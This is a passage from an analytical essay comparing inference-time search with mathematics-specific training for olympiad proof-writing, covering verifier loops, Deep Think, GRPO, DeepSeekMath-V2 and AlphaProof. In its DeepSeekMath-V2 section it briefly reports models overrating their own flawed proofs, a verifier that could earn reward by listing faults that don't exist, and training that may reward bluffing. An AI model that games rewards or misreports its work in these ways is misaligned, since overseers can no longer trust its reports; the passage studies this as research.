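It is unclear how accurate real verifiers are. Huang and Yang write that theirs seldom missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss, but they didn't measure this. Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured something close to it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They asked five models to sort 1,000 proofs into four grades without a reference solution. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate at 54%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 44%, where guessing would give about 25%. Accepting or rejecting a proof is easier than choosing between four grades, so these aren't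 error rates for the loop, but they give reason to doubt that a single favourable verdict is strong evidence that a proof is correct.

The matching overestimates from NVIDIA's two sets of AI graders in 2026 are also some evidence of shared blind spots.

### Three public models on the IMO 2025 problems

Huang and Yang ran their loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5, without web search, code or any other tools. With each model, the loop solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. They report a score of 85.7%, which is 36 points out of 42, one more than five complete solutions earn.

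| Model | MathArena's best of 32 | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% |

The weights didn't change, so extra training can't explain the difference. Contamination can't explain it for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 either, because both were released before the contest. GPT-5 came out afterwards, and its training data might have included the solutions. Huang and Yang reply that this would have raised its baseline score too. That is mostly fair, but a partly memorized solution may help more when the system can repair it.

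The comparison is weaker evidence that revision is better than sampling. Huang and Yang don't report how many runs or tokens each solution took, and the loop may have used much more computation than 32 drafts and a tournament. MathArena also averaged its scores over four attempts, while the loop's score rests on one successful solution to each problem. The result shows what a fixed model can achieve with enough inference compute, but not how reliably it can do so or how much compute it needs.

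The best-known objection was that the first two versions of the paper gave the model hints, to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Huang and Yang replied that the hints only narrowed the search. In the third version, they removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and solved both problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using more compute. In the fourth, all three models solved all five problems without hints.

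This answers the charge that the model needed to be told the method. We still can't tell how much the hints helped, because "higher computational cost" could mean twice as many runs or fifty times as many. If it was fifty, a person's choice of method accounted for a large part of the original result.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the obvious arrangement with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Its proof assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. Revising the details couldn't fix this argument, because solving the problem required a different idea.

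The best evidence for the loop comes from an independent test by MathArena, which ran Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The contest took place after the code came out. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the loop it scored 94.5% and would have come third. The contest covers undergraduate mathematics, so the prompts were useful beyond IMO problems.

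### The loop on newly written problems

Results were much less impressive on a harder test, IMO-ProofBench, which Google DeepMind built while preparing for the 2025 contest. It has 60 proof problems, and human experts mark each out of seven. The basic half ranges from easier problems to medium IMO difficulty. The advanced half simulates five complete IMO exams, with 18 new problems written by IMO medallists, six altered problems from IMO 2024 and the six from USAMO 2025.

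Luong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the advanced half with and without Huang and Yang's loop. Their percentages convert into these points:

| Problems | Maximum | Model alone | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 126 | 20 | 22 |
| IMO 2024, altered | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| USAMO 2025 | 42 | 14 | 22 |
| All advanced | 210 | 37 | 52 |

The loop gained 15 points, but only two came from the 18 new problems. Luong and colleagues see the contrast between new and published problems as a sign of possible overfitting. The loop has no memory of its own, but it could help a model complete a solution that it has partly memorized. The new problems may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization, and a couple of lucky or unlucky proofs could change the gain noticeably.

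On the basic half, the loop raised the score from 55% to 70%. Together with the university contest result, this suggests that revision helps most when the model can already solve much of the problem, and helps little when its drafts contain no good idea. The IMO 2025 result fits this pattern less well, since the loop raised Grok 4's score from 21% to 86%. However, the two teams may have given the loop different numbers of runs, and Problems 1 to 5 of that contest were fairly easy by IMO standards.

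Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced half and 61.1% on the new problems in that half, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with the loop scored 24.8% and 17.5%. These scores don't separate the effect of Deep Think's mathematical training from that of its parallel thinking, but they make it unlikely that running the ordinary model with a good set of prompts could have replaced everything Google added.

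### Parallel thinking and its scaling curves

According to a description that Willison quotes, Deep Think's parallel thinking lets Gemini revise and combine ideas before it answers. This differs from a vote among separate attempts, because an idea from one line of work can influence another. Google doesn't say how many ideas the model pursues, how it compares them or what information passes between them.

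In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the company's Deep Think on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench at many levels of inference compute. They used the gold-medal version from July 2025 and an internal version from January 2026. They ran each problem once at each level, without tools, and human experts graded the answers. With only one run, the researchers could not pick the best of several results, but the curves are noisier.

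For the July version, increasing the compute by orders of magnitude gave substantial gains, and then the score levelled off. The researchers responded by training the model further. The January version needed about 100 times less compute for the same score. In the notation used earlier, with *T*₀ for the July training and *T*₁ for the January training,

*S*(*T*₁, *C*) ≈ *S*(*T*₀, 100*C*)

This holds only for scores that both versions can reach. The gold-medal version's best published score was 65.7%, while *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) reports that the January version reached about 90% at its largest budget. Using about 100 times as much inference compute could make up for older training below the plateau, but no amount that Google tested raised the older version's score above it. This is some of the clearest evidence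 that how much inference compute raises scores depends on what the model has learned.

Feng and colleagues attribute the shift in the curve to the recipes behind the gold-medal model and to new technical improvements, which they don't describe, so it isn't clear that mathematical training caused it. The underlying model may also have changed. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes the gold-medal system as a version of Gemini 2.5, whereas InfoQ (2026) reports that Google's later research agent runs on Gemini 3 Deep Think. If the January version was also a Gemini 3 model, better pretraining could explain part of the reduction in compute.

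A milder form of contamination is also possible. Google used this benchmark to pick its most promising systems before the 2025 contest, so the models it kept may suit these 30 problems slightly better than others of the same difficulty. That could inflate the scores by a few points, but the effect would have to be very strong to explain a hundredfold saving.

The January version also solved Problem 6 from IMO 2025, with an extreme amount of compute and small changes to the prompt. Feng and colleagues don't claim that the problem was strictly unseen, since it had been public for six months, but the model's knowledge cutoff was before that contest. If the solution was the model's own, a better-trained model with enough inference-time compute can solve even the kind of problem that Huang and Yang's loop couldn't.

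The January version reached lower scores outside olympiad mathematics. On FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, its score rose unevenly with compute and reached only about 38%. Mathematicians who examined the answers found that errors and invented facts became a serious problem in longer arguments. Feng and colleagues concluded that more inference compute alone would not be enough for research mathematics.

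### Adding a separate verifier to Deep Think

They next built Aletheia, a research agent that runs Deep Think in a loop. A generator writes a candidate solution, and a verifier approves it, sends it to a reviser for minor repairs, or rejects it as critically flawed, in which case the generator starts again. The loop stops when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a set limit.

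Restarting is important because small repairs may not fix a proof based on a bad idea. Huang and Yang's loop keeps revising one proof until it accepts the proof or abandons the run, while Aletheia can discard a proof and start again as soon as the verifier finds a fundamental flaw.

Feng and colleagues reported that Aletheia scored 95.1% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench without internet access. Wizwand's results page, *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, later listed it at 91.9%. The lower figure is only about four points out of 210 above Deep Think's score at its largest budget with the same base model. Aletheia's more useful advantage is that it reached its score with less compute, although its researchers couldn't control the total exactly because the number of rounds varies. On the PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46%, compared with 38% for Deep Think.

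The verifier also lets Aletheia return no solution to a problem. By the researchers' first count, it returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad problems and earned 98.3% of the marks on those. On the PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems but was right on more than 82% of those it answered. A score out of all the problems doesn't show the value of leaving some unanswered. A mathematician can use ten proofs, eight of them correct, far more easily than twenty proofs with nine correct.

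### Does a hand-built loop count as general-purpose?

Huang and Yang's system is general-purpose by the first two of the four meanings given at the start, because it writes in ordinary language and uses the same weights the models use for every other task. The third meaning concerns how Google, xAI and OpenAI trained the models, which the loop doesn't change. The system is not general-purpose by the fourth meaning, because people designed the procedure and wrote prompts for olympiad proofs. For example, the verifier prompt tells the model to act as a grader for an IMO-level exam.

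Still, without the two hints, those prompts contain little mathematics. They contain instructions to justify each step, report partial results honestly and list faults clearly, which might apply equally well to a legal argument. Moshkov and colleagues cite related methods in other fields, including one that revises computer programs after running them. Any standard that excluded this loop would also exclude Google's 2025 entry, whose instructions included general tips on IMO problems.

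Anyone can copy the six steps into a system that writes medical advice or business plans, but the ability to recognise a mistake is harder to carry over. If the model can't tell a sound plan from a merely plausible one, the loop will stop when the plan looks convincing. The procedure's gains therefore depend on the verifier's skill, which in mathematics may itself come from a great deal of mathematical training.

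### Checking inside one response

A model can also draft, criticize and rewrite a proof within a single chain of thought, as Claude Opus 5 had to on the 2026 IMO problems.

With internal checking, the model can test a lemma before building on it, while an external verifier usually receives the finished proof. The model also has a record of which approaches failed and why. A loop that passes on only the latest proof and its bug report may lose that record, and the model may then repeat a failed approach.

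A model can be a poor judge of a long argument it has just constructed. Feng and colleagues found that when they separated the written solution from the thinking behind it, the same model noticed flaws it had missed before. They offer two possible reasons but didn't test which is right. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long chain of thought may make a false conclusion look well supported because so much of the preceding text leads to it. Either way, checking the proof without that thinking removes the misleading context, although it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

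Better training can enable a model to do some of the loop's checking and revising itself. OpenAI's 2025 model responded that it couldn't solve Problem 6, and Sequoia Capital attributes that response to training. Aletheia gets a similar result by having a verifier reject every attempt. Higher token limits also help. Huang and Yang needed a second request partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, and Opus 5 could use nearly eight times as many in one attempt.

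That makes the external loop less necessary for olympiad problems than it was in 2025, at least for the strongest models. None of Opus 5's 24 proofs failed, so a loop would have had nothing to repair. For weaker models, and for problems that strong models still get wrong, a separate check takes little compute and still makes use of ability that a single response doesn't show.

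## How models are trained specifically for mathematics

Longer reasoning, voting and revision all depend on skills that a model learned in training. Developers have taught models those skills by training them on more mathematical text and by rewarding correct answers, proofs that another model accepts, and proofs that a computer program can verify.

### Reading more mathematics

Continued pretraining further trains an existing base model with next-token prediction on mostly mathematical text. The resulting base model usually still needs fine-tuning before it can follow instructions.

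Google used this method in 2022 to make Minerva from PaLM, its general-purpose language model. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, collected 38.5 billion tokens from research papers and from web pages containing formulas. They kept the mathematical notation intact when cleaning the web pages, so the model trained on whole equations. About 5% of the training mixture was ordinary text that PaLM had already been trained on.

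The largest version of Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, answered 33.6% of the MATH problems correctly, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a general model of the same size. Minerva could write at most 512 tokens per answer, so the gain can't come from long reasoning. Even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, beating PaLM, which was more than 60 times its size and needed roughly 60 times as much computation for each token.

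Voting also raised scores, especially for the stronger model. The largest Minerva model gained 17 points with 64 attempts per problem, while the smallest gained 11 points with 256.

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected mathematical text for the Chinese company DeepSeek from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish 500,000 known mathematical pages from 500,000 other pages, used it to rank the pages in Common Crawl, and kept the highest-ranked ones. Next they looked for websites where the classifier had picked more than a tenth of the pages, marked the mathematical parts of those sites by hand, and retrained the classifier with the new examples. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They deleted passages that overlapped with the test problems.

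The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had been trained largely on code. It was then trained on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from the new corpus, enough to cover that corpus more than once. Its MATH score rose from 12.5% to 36.2%, slightly above the largest Minerva model's score.

Some of that gain could have come from more training of any kind, so the researchers tested this on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training it on another 400 billion tokens of general text raised its MATH score from 3.0% to 3.2%, and a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics raised it to 14.4%. The subject of the text clearly mattered much more than the quantity, at least for a small model on school problems.

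The kind of mathematical text mattered as well. Training on research papers alone did not noticeably improve either of the two models that Shao and colleagues tried. They warned that they hadn't tested papers mixed with other data, or in larger models. Still, papers supplied more than half of Minerva's mathematical tokens, so most of its improvement may have come from its web pages.

By 2024 Alibaba's Qwen team had a corpus of 700 billion tokens, which it soon expanded to more than a trillion. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team used one generation of mathematical models to write problems and solutions for the next.

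| Model | Mathematical corpus | General model's MATH score | Score after mathematical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters | 38.5 billion tokens | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 120 billion tokens | 12.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2-Math, 72 billion | 700 billion tokens | 51.1% | 61.5% |

The Qwen comparison is slightly inexact because the team started from an intermediate checkpoint of the general model rather than the finished one. Even so, the general model scored far above Minerva, and training on a much larger corpus produced a smaller gain. The next version, Qwen2.5-Math, reached 66.8%, but it also started from a newer general model, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the larger corpus.

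These models learned to write short solutions. The Qwen team trained with a window of about 4,000 tokens, which is too short for the very long chains of thought that later reasoning models produce. A correct answer could also rest on faulty or incomplete reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked a sample of Minerva's correct answers by hand and estimated that this was true of 8% overall and 30% on the hardest MATH problems, which are still much easier than olympiad problems.

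### Rewarding correct answers

Continued pretraining trains a model to predict mathematical writing, but doesn't test whether it can solve problems. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems and trains it on the results. The DeepSeekMath paper introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many later developers adopted.

A reward is informative only when compared with the expected reward. A correct answer should change the model a lot if the model usually gets the problem wrong, and very little if the problem is easy. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trained a second network to predict the reward, and that network was typically about as large as the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the prediction with the average reward of several attempts at the same problem, which saves a lot of memory.

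The input is a set of problems with known answers. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, which earn rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, and so on. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six wrong attempts less probable. The advantages add up to zero, and each correct attempt has three times the weight of a wrong one.

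When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct attempt includes a false start, training reinforces the false start along with the correction. But over many thousands of problems, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so on balance the model learns to take them. A model can learn to backtrack this way without demonstrations.

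Two safeguards keep the updates small. The algorithm gives a token no further credit once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference version. Some later recipes loosen these limits. *AgentMath* (2025), for example, drops the penalty to let the model explore more freely. It also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the attempts earn the same reward.

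If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore kept only problems that their models solved in two to five of eight attempts. They regarded the harder ones as beyond what the model could learn from. Training on a collection of IMO problems this way does not directly help a model that never solves any of them.

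Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct attempt. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a group of eight has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct attempt, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64.

Fine-tuning on worked examples raised DeepSeekMath's score on the MATH benchmark from 36.2% to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 144,000 questions then raised it to 51.7%. In this first test of GRPO, the rewards came from a model trained to recognise correct answers, whereas many later methods base them on a direct check of the answer.

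GRPO's five-point gain is modest beside the 24 points from continued pretraining. Shao and colleagues also found that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote but not the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. They took this as a sign that GRPO made correct answers more frequent without adding much basic ability. But they had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to find and fix a mistake. DeepSeek later used GRPO with far longer chains of thought to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

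GRPO was still the usual baseline in October 2026. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a new variant on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Across five mathematics tests, the variant beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 6.0 percentage points when each model had one attempt at a problem, but by only 2.1 points when each had four. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve some of the time.

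### Rewarding proofs that a model accepts

GRPO requires a score for every attempt, but an answer key can't score a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs. They started with a general base model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and trained it to verify proofs, check the verifier's criticisms, and write proofs.

To produce training data for the verifier, an existing DeepSeek model attempted 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of contests. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving a score *s* of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier was trained to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If it predicted *s*′, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

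Under that reward, a verifier can get full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the faults it lists don't exist. To prevent this, the researchers added a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both ratings, so the rise may partly reflect the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

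The generator, which writes the proofs, could then learn from the verifier's scores. But when Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that honesty about the proof also counted. For a response in the right format, the reward is

*R* = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × (meta-verifier's rating)

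Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof and *s*′ is the score the generator gave itself. If the meta-verifier fully accepts the self-assessment, the rewards work out as follows:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model receives some reward for acknowledging that its proof has failed, but none for claiming that a failed proof is correct. It receives much more for finding and fixing the error before it finishes, so the reward trains it to check and revise its work within a single response.

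As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the verifier needed new examples. The researchers automated most of the labelling. They generated many criticisms of each proof and had the meta-verification step check each one several times. If enough of the criticisms that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no criticism held up, it received full marks. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

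DeepSeek's automatic labelling of proofs is a good answer to Terence Tao's worry that nobody could hire enough people to grade a model's proofs, since experts were needed mainly to get the process started. But if every criticism misses the same error, the procedure labels a false proof as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it. In DeepSeek's quality checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but these checks would not reveal errors that the experts also missed.

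For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek combined this training with a search that repeatedly checked and revised proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of a problem, made 512 rewrites in each round, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 of its checks or after 16 rounds. If every rewrite was also checked 64 times, a full search would produce more than 8,000 proofs and half a million checks for a single problem.

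With this search, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also solved four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs. All three contests took place before DeepSeek published the model, so contamination may have raised the scores.

The contest scores reflect the combined effect of training and search. In a smaller experiment, Shao and colleagues gave the model 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, from which the Jury picks the contest problems, and let it reread and revise each proof up to seven times. Its average score rose substantially with the number of revisions, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the model's own verifier marked the proofs. The result is what one would expect if training in honest self-assessment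 had made the extra computation more useful.

### Rewarding proofs that a program can check

AlphaProof, the main part of Google DeepMind's 2024 system, wrote its proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically, so it didn't need a model to grade them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each point in a proof, Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A search program then explores the most promising steps, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

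The network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, going through them about 50 times. It then trained by imitating about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

AlphaProof then needed problems to train on, but people had translated far too few into Lean. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro as a translator and turned about a million ordinary problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Shortly before the 2024 contest, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems on its first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, which AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Translation errors therefore made some problems less relevant but did not put false proofs into the training data.

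In each training cycle, the system picked a statement, tried to prove or disprove it, and had Lean check the result. The network then trained only on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. The system favored statements that it had solved on some recent attempts but not on others, much as the Qwen team had kept problems of intermediate difficulty. It spent more search time on statements it kept failing to solve. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI processors running for a day. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more.

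Training also made search more productive. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more steps. The two versions of Gemini Deep Think differed in the same way.

For problems that search alone couldn't solve, AlphaProof used what Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help with a proof, and then variants of those, until there were hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof repeated its whole training cycle on the variants and the original problem, and stopped when it had a proof.

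The researchers measured its results at several budgets, on 258 past IMO problems and 189 Putnam problems. The IMO set excludes geometry.

| Average computation per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

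Going from two minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computation by 360 and adds about 11 points on each test. Going from 12 hours to 500 days multiplies it by another 1,000 and adds about 15 or 17 points, depending on the test.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof trained for two to three days on variants of each of the three problems it solved. This method is both inference-time compute, because it began after AlphaProof was given the problem, and mathematics-specific training, because it changed the model's weights by training on mathematics.

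Gemini, a general-purpose model, also helped. Some problems required finding an answer before proving it, so Gemini used Python to generate 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Human experts translated the official problems into Lean. In a side experiment, Google's automatic translator also translated all three problems that AlphaProof solved, so human translation may not have been essential to solving them.

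Lean's library lacked much of the geometry that olympiads use, so Google needed a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2. It builds on the original AlphaGeometry, whose training data contained no human proofs. As Ju and Dong explain, a program added points to random diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the smallest set of facts that implied it. A language model learned from these artificial proofs which extra points are worth adding to a diagram. The method works because a program can exhaustively deduce the consequences of a geometric diagram, which is possible in few other subjects.

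### Mathematical training inside general-purpose models

Most of these methods began in models built only for mathematics and then moved into general ones. For example, DeepSeek used the proof rewards from DeepSeekMath-V2 to train V3.2-Speciale, a version of its general model. Training on mathematics can also improve other abilities, which makes it useful even to a company that doesn't care about olympiads. After its extra pretraining, DeepSeekMath scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while the finished version of the coding model it came from scored 49.1%. But its score on one of two programming tests fell from 60.4% to 52.6%, so a developer has to balance the mixture of training data.

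NVIDIA's recipe for the 2026 IMO gives the clearest picture of what a modern stage of proof training contains. Moshkov and colleagues started with the general-purpose Nemotron 3 Ultra and 15,879 difficult proof problems. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another general model, write several proofs of each, and revise the unsuccessful ones up to three times. Models also graded the proofs and checked the grades. After filtering, the fine-tuning data had 414,890 examples:

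| Task | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof | 58,543 | 14% |
| Revising a proof | 67,971 | 16% |
| Verifying a proof | 236,360 | 57% |
| Checking an assessment | 52,016 | 13% |

More than two thirds of the examples teach the model to judge mathematics rather than produce it. This balance suits a model that will work in a verify-and-revise loop, where it checks proofs far more often than it writes them. Examples could be up to about 426,000 tokens long, roughly 100 times the limit in the Qwen team's 2024 fine-tuning. Much of what this training adds is the ability to use a lot of computation on one problem.

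Separately, NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to the released model, using 9,597 problems. The model had solved each of them in one to three of four attempts, as judged by V3.2-Speciale, so it could already prove thousands of contest problems some of the time. Moshkov and colleagues used DeepSeek's reward but left out the part for honest self-assessment because their system uses separate checks.

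Like SU-01's recipe, NVIDIA's relied on mathematical training that DeepSeek had already done. Its own training budget therefore understates the specialised work behind it.

The share of mathematics in a general model's training changes from stage to stage, so a single percentage can't describe it. A model can be trained on broad data early on and heavily on mathematics at the end, as OLMo 2 was in its final round of reinforcement learning.

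The companies behind the strongest closed models disclose much less. Google published how many problems and processor-days went into AlphaProof, but gave no such figures when it announced Deep Think's gold-medal score. OpenAI gave none in its statements about its 2025 model, and Anthropic gave none in its account of Claude Opus 5. Outsiders don't know how many proof problems the last three models trained on, who or what graded the attempts, or how much of the reinforcement learning was mathematical.

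These gaps matter because specialised proof training can use a small set of problems. NVIDIA's fine-tuning examples came from fewer than 16,000 distinct problems, which any large developer could add to its general training data without noticeably changing the overall mix.

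## General and specialist models under the same search

NVIDIA's work for the 2026 IMO comes closest to a controlled comparison of mathematics-specific training and inference compute. Moshkov and colleagues applied the same search to one general checkpoint and two specialist models made from it, using the same 30 proof problems.

### Three checkpoints and one search

The general checkpoint is the released version of Nemotron 3 Ultra. One specialist was fine-tuned further on proofs, and the other was trained further with reinforcement learning (RL).

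In each run, a single checkpoint wrote 128 drafts for each problem and checked each draft up to 64 times. The program accepted a proof only if at least 60 checks returned a usable score and all of those gave full marks. If no proof passed, the same checkpoint rewrote its 32 best proofs four times each and checked the results, for up to eight rounds in all.

Twenty of the problems came from a new collection that NVIDIA created with Titu Andreescu, an olympiad author, and the other ten came from recent contests. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked each proof out of seven, so the maximum was 210 points. If their marks differed by more than two points, the judges marked the proof again after seeing each other's assessments. The lowest final mark counted.

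| Stage | General | RL specialist | Fine-tuned specialist | RL minus general | Fine-tuned minus general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34 | 47 | 70 | 13 | 36 |
| Round 2 | 72 | 82 | 98 | 10 | 26 |
| Round 3 | 93 | 109 | 112 | 16 | 19 |
| Round 4 | 114 | 137 | 126 | 23 | 12 |
| Round 5 | 128 | 137 | 140 | 9 | 12 |
| Round 6 | 142 | 151 | 147 | 9 | 5 |
| Round 7 | 142 | 151 | 147 | 9 | 5 |
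| Round 8 | 145 | 152 | 147 | 7 | 2 |
| End-to-end total | 162 | 180 | 165 | 18 | 3 |

In the rows for rounds 1 to 8, a problem scores zero until the checkpoint accepts a proof of it. The end-to-end total also counts the best remaining proof for each problem that never had a proof accepted.

From round 1 to round 8, the search added 111 points to the general checkpoint's score, 105 to the RL specialist's and 77 to the fine-tuned specialist's. The fine-tuned specialist started with more than twice the general checkpoint's score, but the general checkpoint passed that starting score after one round of revision.

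This experiment includes the measurement missing from Ord's estimate, the score of the less specialised model with the larger compute budget. The improvement from the general checkpoint after one round to a specialist after eight can therefore be divided in either order:

| Specialist | Order | Gain from training | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Training first | 13 | 105 |
| RL | Search first | 7 | 111 |
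| Fine-tuned | Training first | 36 | 77 |
| Fine-tuned | Search first | 2 | 111 |

Search accounts for at least two thirds of the improvement in every case. The interaction is also negative. With *T*₀ for the general checkpoint, *T*₁ for a specialist, *C*₀ for one round and *C*₁ for eight, it is

*S*(*T*₁, *C*₁) − *S*(*T*₁, *C*₀) − *S*(*T*₀, *C*₁) + *S*(*T*₀, *C*₀)

This comes to −6 for the RL specialist and −34 for the fine-tuned one. Training and compute partly replaced each other in NVIDIA's test, because eight rounds of search let the general checkpoint solve many problems that a specialist solved in one round. In the invented example earlier, training and compute achieved far more together than separately.

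### Why the gain from search is smaller than it looks

Those round-by-round scores exaggerate the effect of the later rounds, because a nearly complete proof gets no points until the checkpoint accepts it. In a separate run, the three judges marked the RL specialist's best first-round proof for each problem, whether or not the system had accepted it, and the total was 135 points. The specialist's final score was 180, so by this measure the later rounds added about 45 points, compared with 105 in the round-by-round scores. The comparison is only approximate because the separate run used eight different prompts for the drafts.

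Round 1 is already a large search, with 128 drafts per problem and thousands of checks, so the experiment measures the effect of further revision. The gain over a single answer could be much larger.

Acceptance also depends on how strictly each checkpoint grades its own proofs. The fine-tuned specialist accepted proofs for 21 problems, and all 21 earned full marks. The general checkpoint accepted proofs for 23, which earned 145 of a possible 161 points. The search on a problem stops once a proof is accepted, so when the general checkpoint accepted a flawed proof, it could not go on to write a better one.

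### Equal rounds, unequal tokens

The checkpoints had the same number of attempts, but their attempts differed greatly in length. Moshkov and colleagues published token counts for several combinations of first-round drafts, and subtracting one count from another gives a figure for each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Tokens for 128 drafts of all 30 problems | Average tokens per draft |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.30 billion | 78,000 |
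| RL specialist | 0.76 billion | 198,000 |
| Fine-tuned specialist | 1.60 billion | 417,000 |

These counts come from a run that combined all three checkpoints, so they may not exactly match the counts in the runs that produced the scores. The RL specialist's count does roughly match, since its drafts took about 0.83 billion tokens in its own run.

One round of drafts from the fine-tuned specialist therefore used about as many tokens as five rounds from the general checkpoint, if the general checkpoint's rewrites were about as long as its drafts. The specialist had 70 points after one round, and the general checkpoint had 128 after five. The token estimate leaves out checking, but the gap in points is large enough that the specialist's early lead would probably disappear at equal compute. Much of the benefit of fine-tuning in round 1 may have come from longer reasoning.

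That doesn't make the specialised training useless. The same token counts allow a fairer test, in which the RL specialist verifies every proof and the judges mark the best one for each problem:

| Drafts per problem | Generation tokens | Problems with an accepted proof | Score of best proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 RL | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
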